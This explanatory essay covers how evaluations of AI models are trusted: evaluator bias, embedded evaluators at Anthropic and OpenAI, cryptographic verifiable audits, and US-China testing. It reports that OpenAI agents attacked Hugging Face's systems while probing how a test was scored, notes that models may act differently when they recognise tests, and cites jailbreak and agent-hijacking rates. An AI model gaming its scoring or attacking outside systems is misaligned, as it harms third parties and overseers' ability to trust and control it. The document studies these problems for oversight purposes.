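Suppose an evaluator runs the test from the earlier example, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, but hides half of the flags at random to keep the developer's goodwill. It reports a flag for 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. A reader who knows about this habit can correct for it. If 10% of models are dangerous, a clean report from this evaluator lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to 6.6%, while one from an unbiased evaluator would lower it to 2.4%.

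Readers who don't know the size of the bias may correct for it differently. After a clean report, one who thinks the evaluator hides nothing will put the probability that the model has the dangerous capability at 2.4%, and one who thinks it hides 90% of its flags will put it at 9.4%. If both restrict models above 5%, only the first will release this one. Because they disagree about the evaluator, more tests by the same evaluator may not settle the disagreement.

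The table shows, for two readers, the probability that a model is dangerous after several clean reports on it. The tests' errors are independent apart from the hidden flags. One reader knows that the evaluator hides half its flags. The other thinks the evaluator is equally likely to hide none of them or 90% of them.

| Clean reports | Bias known | Bias unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.9% |
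| 10 | 0.1% | 3.7% |

The second reader can correct for the bias fairly well after one report. After ten clean reports, she has learned much less than the first reader, because she would also expect ten clean reports from an evaluator that hides nearly everything.

An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still have a bias. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies have given it access and tokens that it also uses in its research. A campaigner may worry that METR needs the companies' goodwill, while a sceptic may worry that its donors and staff already think AI is dangerous. A government institute doesn't depend on a company's sales, but ministers may want to attract investment or show that their country is ahead.

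Suppose an alarmist evaluator flags half of the models that the test clears. Its flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 15%, but its clean report lowers it to 2.4%, just as an unbiased evaluator's would. The developer and the campaigner might therefore do better with two evaluators who have known, opposite biases than with one whose bias is unknown. If the lenient evaluator flags the model or the alarmist one clears it, both parties have good reason to believe that result. If the alarmist evaluator flags the model and the lenient one clears it, the two reports together barely change the probability of danger.

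### Findings against interest

People often give extra weight to a finding that hurts whoever reports it. This is justified only if the evaluator's reluctance to report such findings removes false ones more often than true ones. In the example, the lenient evaluator hides true and false flags equally often, so its flag counts for no more than one from an unbiased evaluator.

That is plausible for a developer, which has a strong incentive to recheck a flag that would delay its product. Suppose it finds and discards 75% of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses only 20% of the true ones. It will then report a flag for 64% of dangerous models and 2.5% of harmless ones. A flag it reports raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 74%, compared with 47% for a flag from an unbiased evaluator.

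The reader also has to know the evaluator's interests. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, it accepted stricter controls but also advertised the model's skill. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the speed that worried regulators, so his agreement wasn't clearly against his interest.

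### Four arrangements compared

The main arrangements for evaluating closed models have different weaknesses.

| Evaluator | Competence | Pressure on honesty | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Know the model best | Company wants to release | Complete | Company decides |
| Tester under contract | Varies by firm | May want the next contract | Whatever the developer grants | May need approval |
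| Government institute | Varies by country | Government has its own aims | Mostly by consent | Government decides |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Depends on a small team | May want to keep its access | Wide, but by agreement | Own conclusions, subject to redaction |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a developer can mislead readers without stating anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been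 more informative. "Less than 2" is a garbling of 1.97 in Blackwell's sense, because it would also describe 1.2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A sceptic who suspects METR of alarmism has some reason to trust its judgement that the risks were low, and a campaigner who suspects it of protecting its access has some reason to trust its judgement about the threshold.

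Neither party can check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would make the risks worse.

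He may be right, but the redactions matter more here than in a field with settled methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young to support safety standards built on opaque judgements. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader can more easily take a trusted chemist's word for a liquid's boiling point than a trusted evaluator's word for what ambiguous company data mean.

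Outside testers under contract have a more obvious conflict of interest if they hope for more work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company shouldn't have other significant business with it.

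A tester may also need the developer's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report. It has the lowest of the company's three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If no review appeared, readers couldn't tell whether SecureBio had found something bad or hadn't finished. A right to announce that the developer had blocked a report would solve that problem, even if the report stayed secret.

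Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring their own testers, but everyone would then have to trust whoever ran the fund. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of the difficulty in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Government institutes don't need a company's fees, and the British one can draw on years of results from the same cyber tests. They have also had early access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it worked with both the American and British institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. But that access depended largely on OpenAI's consent. A campaigner might believe every figure the American institute has published and still wonder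 what it has held back since it stopped publishing its research. Its tests of Chinese models raise another problem, because it belongs to the government of a rival country.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

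Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this arrangement. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model may cause harm earlier, during internal use, and the risk can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluator who can examine training and internal use has a better chance of noticing these problems.

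Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team such access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The agreements differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
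| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Staff whom OpenAI hasn't authorised | Anything OpenAI declines to provide |
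| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact preset categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions | Own conclusions, but nothing on internal-only models |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other developers. METR does not share the embedded team's work with its other researchers, including those with their own Anthropic projects. So the evaluators' independence from Anthropic reassures the public but also gives Anthropic a reason to show them less.

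OpenAI has more control. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI pays only for Transluce's computing and workspace, but it approves the staff who take part.

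Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Both companies let evaluators describe some of the limits on their work, which helps readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare the full and public versions, but this does little for a campaigner who doesn't trust the committee.

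Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but other employees may say less to evaluators if they believe their former colleagues.

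The size of the teams is another problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Suppose three of a company's records each reveal a different incident. A team that could read a random tenth of the records would have only a 27% chance of seeing any of the three. Such a team's findings may be solid evidence, but its failure to find a problem is much weaker evidence that none exists.

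### Audits by promise and by law

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September encourages each to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for that commitment. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their assessors and negotiate the terms, so a signatory could technically keep its promise with an evaluator that has little access.

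Auditors and evaluators also do different jobs. An auditor checks whether a company's claims meet a standard, while an evaluator may investigate a question that has no standard yet. Cotra worries that people are trying to audit AI companies before the companies have made claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to test. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI, for example, is to assess the claim that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. That claim is easier to check than a general claim that the models are safe, but the developer may prefer to make claims it expects evaluators to confirm.

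Illinois requires audits by law, so a company can't drop them when a result becomes inconvenient, as it could with a promise. But how much the requirement achieves depends on the rules about who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor must check. A company that chooses its own auditor may look for a lenient one. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. Anthropic could have passed such an audit both before and after it dropped its promise to pause. Stricter rules would cost more and could give auditors more secrets to protect, which is the developers' main argument against wide access.

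### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own investigation, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published another, but the public couldn't repeat either.

Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research's 2026 publication of the same title gives the period under study as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR did the work without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

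Both accounts connected the attack to the evaluation the agents were taking. OpenAI attributed the agents' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how one test's scoring worked. But the accounts weren't fully independent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had worked separately.

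Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, rather than one or two. The investigators also needed skill to use the records, because about 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An evaluator who took every record at face value would have made mistakes.

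OpenAI admitted in its report that it had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The admission was clearly against OpenAI's interest, so readers have good reason to believe it. It is weaker evidence of the company's candour, though, because OpenAI knew that outsiders who had worked in its offices were about to publish too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

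Parties with opposed aims have since used the incident in their arguments. Apollo Research cites it as a reason to embed evaluators. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI and California agree that the attack happened. This doesn't show that the state relied on METR's report, since it could have used OpenAI's own.

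Some readers accepted the outside findings but objected that the investigators lacked the kind of access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. Their objection applies most strongly to what the report leaves out. Six days were enough to establish that hundreds of agents took part, but not to rule out other problems.

### Proving which test gave which score

A verifiable audit reduces how much readers have to take on trust. It uses cryptography and protected computer hardware in a five-step process to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without revealing the model or the questions.

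1. The developer runs the model's file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one number in the file would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same one. The developer publishes the hash, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
2. The evaluator does the same for the questions, the scoring program and the settings, such as how many attempts the model gets. It adds a long random string first, so that nobody can guess a question and check the guess against the hash.
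3. Both parties send their files, encrypted, to a protected part of a computer chip. The chip is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens there.
4. A program inside the protected area checks both files against the published hashes, runs the test and releases only the score. Both parties have inspected this program beforehand, because it could otherwise leak the questions or alter the result.
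5. The chip signs a statement that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the test and the program. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the chip's maker.

A campaigner can then confirm that the developer didn't swap in a weaker model, and the developer can confirm that the evaluator didn't add harder questions after seeing the answers. Neither has to trust the other's account of the test, but both have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security. A mathematical proof of the whole calculation could remove the need for a trusted chip, but for large models such a proof takes far more computing than running the test. Protected hardware takes less computing, but a frontier model runs on many chips, so all of them and the connections between them need protection.

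The proof covers only the run it describes. Suppose a developer can run five independent versions of the 80%/10% test and publish only one result. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each version but a 67% chance of passing at least one. A published pass would lower the probability of danger from 10% to only 7%, even though the signature was genuine. To prevent this, the parties could agree on the full list of tests in advance and have the chip record every run in a public log.

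The developer could also test one model and sell another. Customers can detect this only if the computers that serve the model produce signed statements of its hash, which can be compared with the hash of the tested model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the two models may legitimately differ because evaluators want a version that doesn't refuse requests. The developer would then have to prove how it made one version from the other, or ask readers to take its word for it.

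A signature also does not show that the test was a good one. An audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model scored 12% on a set of questions that have little to do with making a weapon. It could also prove that the evaluators gave the model too few tokens, if the settings were public and someone knew how many it needed. The questions can stay secret only if each side has experts it trusts to read them.

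The method also suits some tests better than others. A multiple-choice test can easily run inside a protected environment, and so can a simulated network if the evaluator commits to the whole simulation. But a trial such as Anthropic's virology study depends on people using the model over several days, and a chip can't confirm that the control group had no other help or that the graders applied the rubric fairly.

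## Evaluations between rival states

Proofs of this kind would suit the United States and China, which have little reason to trust each other's claims about AI. Each wants to lead and would see the other's lead as a loss. But a criminal who used a model to spread a pathogen could do as much harm in Shanghai as in Chicago, so both governments would want to know if such a model existed. If one of them rejects an evaluation, no court or regulator can make it reconsider.

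The best-known cases of one government testing the other country's models come from CAISI, the American institute now called CAISSI.

### "Adversary AI"

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

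DeepSeek did worse on security. Agents using its most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick to get round refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

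Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The word "adversary" also appears in CAISI's list of duties, so the label doesn't depend on how the models scored.

Lutnick's conclusion went well beyond the results. Poor performance is a reason to buy another product, but it isn't in itself a danger. The security results support a warning about the models that CAISI tested, but not about foreign AI in general, since the only foreign models in the comparison were Chinese. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous", but his reason was that attackers were using them. Weak models and capable ones can both be dangerous, in different ways. Still, a reader in Beijing might wonder whether any result would have led US officials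 to call a Chinese model safe.

Some of the criticism came from Americans. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack dressed up as science and pointed out that it had found no spyware or back doors. DeepSeek's own researchers had published a different assessment in *Nature* that month, rating their R1 model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with a separate filter. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter, so testing the model alone is more relevant to misuse by attackers than testing it with the filter, which is how customers of DeepSeek's own service use it.

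The finding about political narratives is the hardest one for the two governments to share. CAISI published a more detailed version in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI treats a higher score as a sign of more censorship. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so an official in Beijing might think 26% was too low. Both governments could accept that the model agreed with about 26% of a published list when asked in Chinese, but they couldn't both accept a score that counts agreement as a fault.

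### A second look at DeepSeek

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The text refers to "PRC models" instead of adversary AI, and no minister comments on it. CAISI also took several steps that address a suspicious reader's doubts. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its own set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two of its nine benchmarks were held out, so developers couldn't have trained on their questions. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

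CAISI combined the scores with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and a computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

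A single ability score hides a large difference between subjects. The table gives simple averages of the scores that CAISI published.

| Model | Mathematics and science (5 benchmarks) | Cyber, software and abstract reasoning (4 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 91% | 49% |

DeepSeek V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and far behind in everything else. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, although mathematics had three benchmarks and cyber only one. DeepSeek V4's cyber score of 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, therefore counts for a fifth of the total.

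The held-out tests give some reason to think that public benchmarks overstate DeepSeek's abilities. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on a public benchmark and 16 points behind on PortBench. But it stayed slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, on both, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token than DeepSeek V4. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved. The finding goes against CAISI's interest, since the institute's job includes keeping America ahead, and this gives a Chinese reader some reason to take its other figures more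 seriously.

### Eight months or four?

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported scores level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Epoch AI has estimated the gap at about four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated it at four to seven months, for cyber tasks only.

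These figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. A lag in months is the time since the leader had an equally good model, so it depends on which abilities are measured. On CAISI's mathematics and science scores, DeepSeek V4 matched a two-month-old model, but adding cyber, software and abstract reasoning makes the lag much longer. Epoch AI combines a larger and different set of benchmarks, so there is no reason to expect its figure to match CAISI's.

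The measured lag also depends on the date of the measurement. Suppose China's leading company releases a model every six months, and each one is eight months behind on the day it comes out. An evaluator who tests each model on release will report a lag of eight months, but the lag will grow to 14 months just before the next release and average 11 over the year.

A comparison between America and China also depends on which models are chosen. Researchers often treat the gap between closed and open-weight models as a gap between the two countries, but OpenAI has released open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

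If a hospital wants to know how soon criminals will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best, it should use the cyber estimate, probably the lower end. If the best closed model came out in April, the hospital should be ready by August. An official who wants to know whether limits on chip exports are slowing China down needs a broad measure, taken the same way every year.

Each side has reasons to prefer both a large and a small estimate of how far China lags behind the United States in AI. American officials can use a long lag to show that their export controls work, and a short one to argue for stricter controls. A Chinese company wants customers to think that it has almost caught up, while a Chinese diplomat may prefer a longer estimate so that Washington feels less threatened. This makes it hard to predict which estimate anyone will favor, but it also means that neither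 side has a fixed interest in one answer.

### What a Chinese reader could accept

DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, so a laboratory in Beijing can check much of CAISI's work without trusting CAISI. It can download the model, run the public benchmarks and compare the scores. It can also look up the token prices behind the cost comparison.

A laboratory could also repeat the 2025 security tests if it knew which attacks CAISI had used. Chinese companies that build agents on DeepSeek's models have more reason than American companies to find out whether an attacker can hijack those agents. The two countries want opposite outcomes in the competition between their companies, but both can use the same test result to fix the same fault.

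PortBench is harder to accept because CAISI keeps it private. A Chinese reader can't tell whether its tasks happen to suit the programming tools on which American companies train their models. Readers also can't check CAISI's claim that it chose its benchmarks in advance. They could if CAISI had published a hash of the list beforehand, as in a verifiable audit. A reader could also accept every score and still reject the eight-month figure, because it depends on giving five subjects equal weight.

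The greatest obstacle may be that the testing goes mostly one way. American officials can examine any Chinese model that is available to download. Chinese laboratories can't do the same with Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. An official in Beijing might think all of CAISI's results are sound and still object to an arrangement in which only one country can examine the other's models.

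### Four risks of working together

Joint testing could deal with that objection, but it has its own risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names four. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps one's own side. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

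They use these risks to compare several kinds of cooperation and conclude that rivals would cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on evaluations. Verification means confirming an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The parties can limit what an inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are written statements of good practice, and if they cover only what both sides already know, neither side reveals much.

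The methods used to find out what a model can do are useful in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and which some developers have since built into their models' instructions. A state that taught its rival better elicitation methods would help the rival get more out of its own models. Even a simple numerical test for a dangerous ability gives a developer a target. Tests of cyber-offence may require knowledge of real defences, and a joint exercise may give each side's staff access to the other's computers and models.

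Bucknall and colleagues made this judgment without measuring the risks or comparing them with the benefits, and they don't advise against joint evaluations. The easier options also carry risks. An inspector could learn about a data centre's security, and a state could hide a flaw in a verification tool and use it later to fake compliance. Countries also bend technical standards to suit their own companies. Verification can't show that a test was worth running, so the two governments would still need to agree on an evaluation.

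Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin with subjects that involve few secrets, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. But CAISI's work on political narratives suggests that the two governments would disagree about what is false. A good subject for joint testing needs to involve few secrets and have a definition of success that both sides share.

| Subject of the test | Could both agree on what counts as success? | Would joint work expose secrets? |
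|---|---|---|
| Political content | No | Few |
| Mathematics | Yes | Few |
| Hijacking of agents | Yes | Some |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Many |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Many |

The last two rows list the dangers that both governments fear most. Mathematics would be easy to test together, but the results would be of little use in judging danger. Hijacking looks like the best place to start, because companies in both countries use agents, and testers can work with invented emails and fake passwords.

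### The experiment of 1988

Rivals have tested each other's most dangerous technology before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by the 1980s, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Its evidence came from seismic waves, and experts disagreed about how to convert the strength of the waves into the power of the explosion. They used formulas of the form

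magnitude = a + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield)

where *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Suppose this difference added 0.3 to the magnitude of a Soviet test. An American who used the Nevada value of *a* would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, and would mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of 356. Washington could measure the waves perfectly and still accuse Moscow wrongly.

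In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions from close by, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened it. The Soviet side favoured seismology. The teams used both methods, and the governments exchanged data on earlier explosions to calibrate the seismic formula. In 1990 they agreed on a new protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

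Several things made the experiment acceptable. The two governments had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier, so they disagreed only about measurement. Each hosted one test and could bring its own instruments. The equipment blocked signals that might have revealed the bomb's design. Both governments also wanted a treaty they could ratify, and an accurate method would protect whichever was keeping to the limit.

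The dispute has a close parallel in AI. CAISI and DeepSeek both had scores for DeepSeek V4 but disagreed about how to turn scores into a position relative to American models. Unlike an explosion's yield, a physical quantity with a unit that both sides accepted, capability has no such unit, and the United States and China have never agreed on what level of it would be too high.

Good elicitation can also help a rival improve its models, whereas measuring a bomb's yield tells a rival very little about how to build a better bomb. A nuclear explosion happens once, at a known place, and the shaking of the ground would reveal a secret repeat, but a company can test one version of a model, retrain it the next day and copy it anywhere. Finally, governments owned the bombs, while private companies own most of the leading models, and the US and Chinese governments can't disclose those companies' secrets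 as easily as their own.

### China's own evaluators

China has institutions that could take part in joint work. The China AI Safety and Development Association deals with the foreign institutes, but it is more a network of existing universities and laboratories than a single testing agency. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published safety commitments, and 17 Chinese companies signed the first batch, according to Bucknall and colleagues' references.

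In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published dangerous-capability evaluations similar to those done in Britain and the United States. Its researchers tested, among other things, whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could copy themselves. They used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. A year later, OpenAI used almost the same words about Astra's cyber capability. The models tested in Shanghai are now old, but the work shows that researchers in China and the United States already use similar threat models and have similar trouble interpreting the results.

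The Chinese government also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. Earlier versions already listed loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. Both governments are therefore worried about some of the same harms, though a list of harms is far from a shared threat model or test.

### What the two governments have said

Official talks on AI grew quickly in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". This subject suits rivals because neither has to admit that it fears the other. In an interview quoted in the article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to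 keep its lead.

In September, China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Three American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and China had called the charge groundless. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

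Neither the Chinese nor the American account of what the two countries agreed mentions testing models. Xinhua's short text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American account was similar but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

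On 10 November, in remarks prepared for a meeting in New York, Bessent said that the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The text doesn't mention testing or best practices. Such summaries are brief, so the omission doesn't mean China has refused to exchange testing methods, but the only public evidence for an exchange is one American official's expectation.

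The same caution applies to the best-known result of the summit. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent adds that the best defence against Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips only days before the summit.

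Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he also said "we have to watch it". His position rules out a treaty that would let an international body stop an American release, but it leaves room for an exchange of testing methods, which would bind nobody.

The incident channel may be easier to set up than any arrangement on evaluations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. A government that gets a warning can check its own networks even if it doesn't fully believe the warning. But direct lines between the two countries have failed before. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy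 in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

### Exchanging methods and accepting results

If the exchange that Bessent expects takes place, neither country will have to trust the other's reports about its models. American testers could explain how many tokens they allow or how they check for faults in the set-up, and Chinese testers could use the advice while keeping their scores secret. This could still make Americans safer if it helped a Chinese company notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model for anyone to download. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions with the Soviet Union. A Soviet accident would have threatened Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

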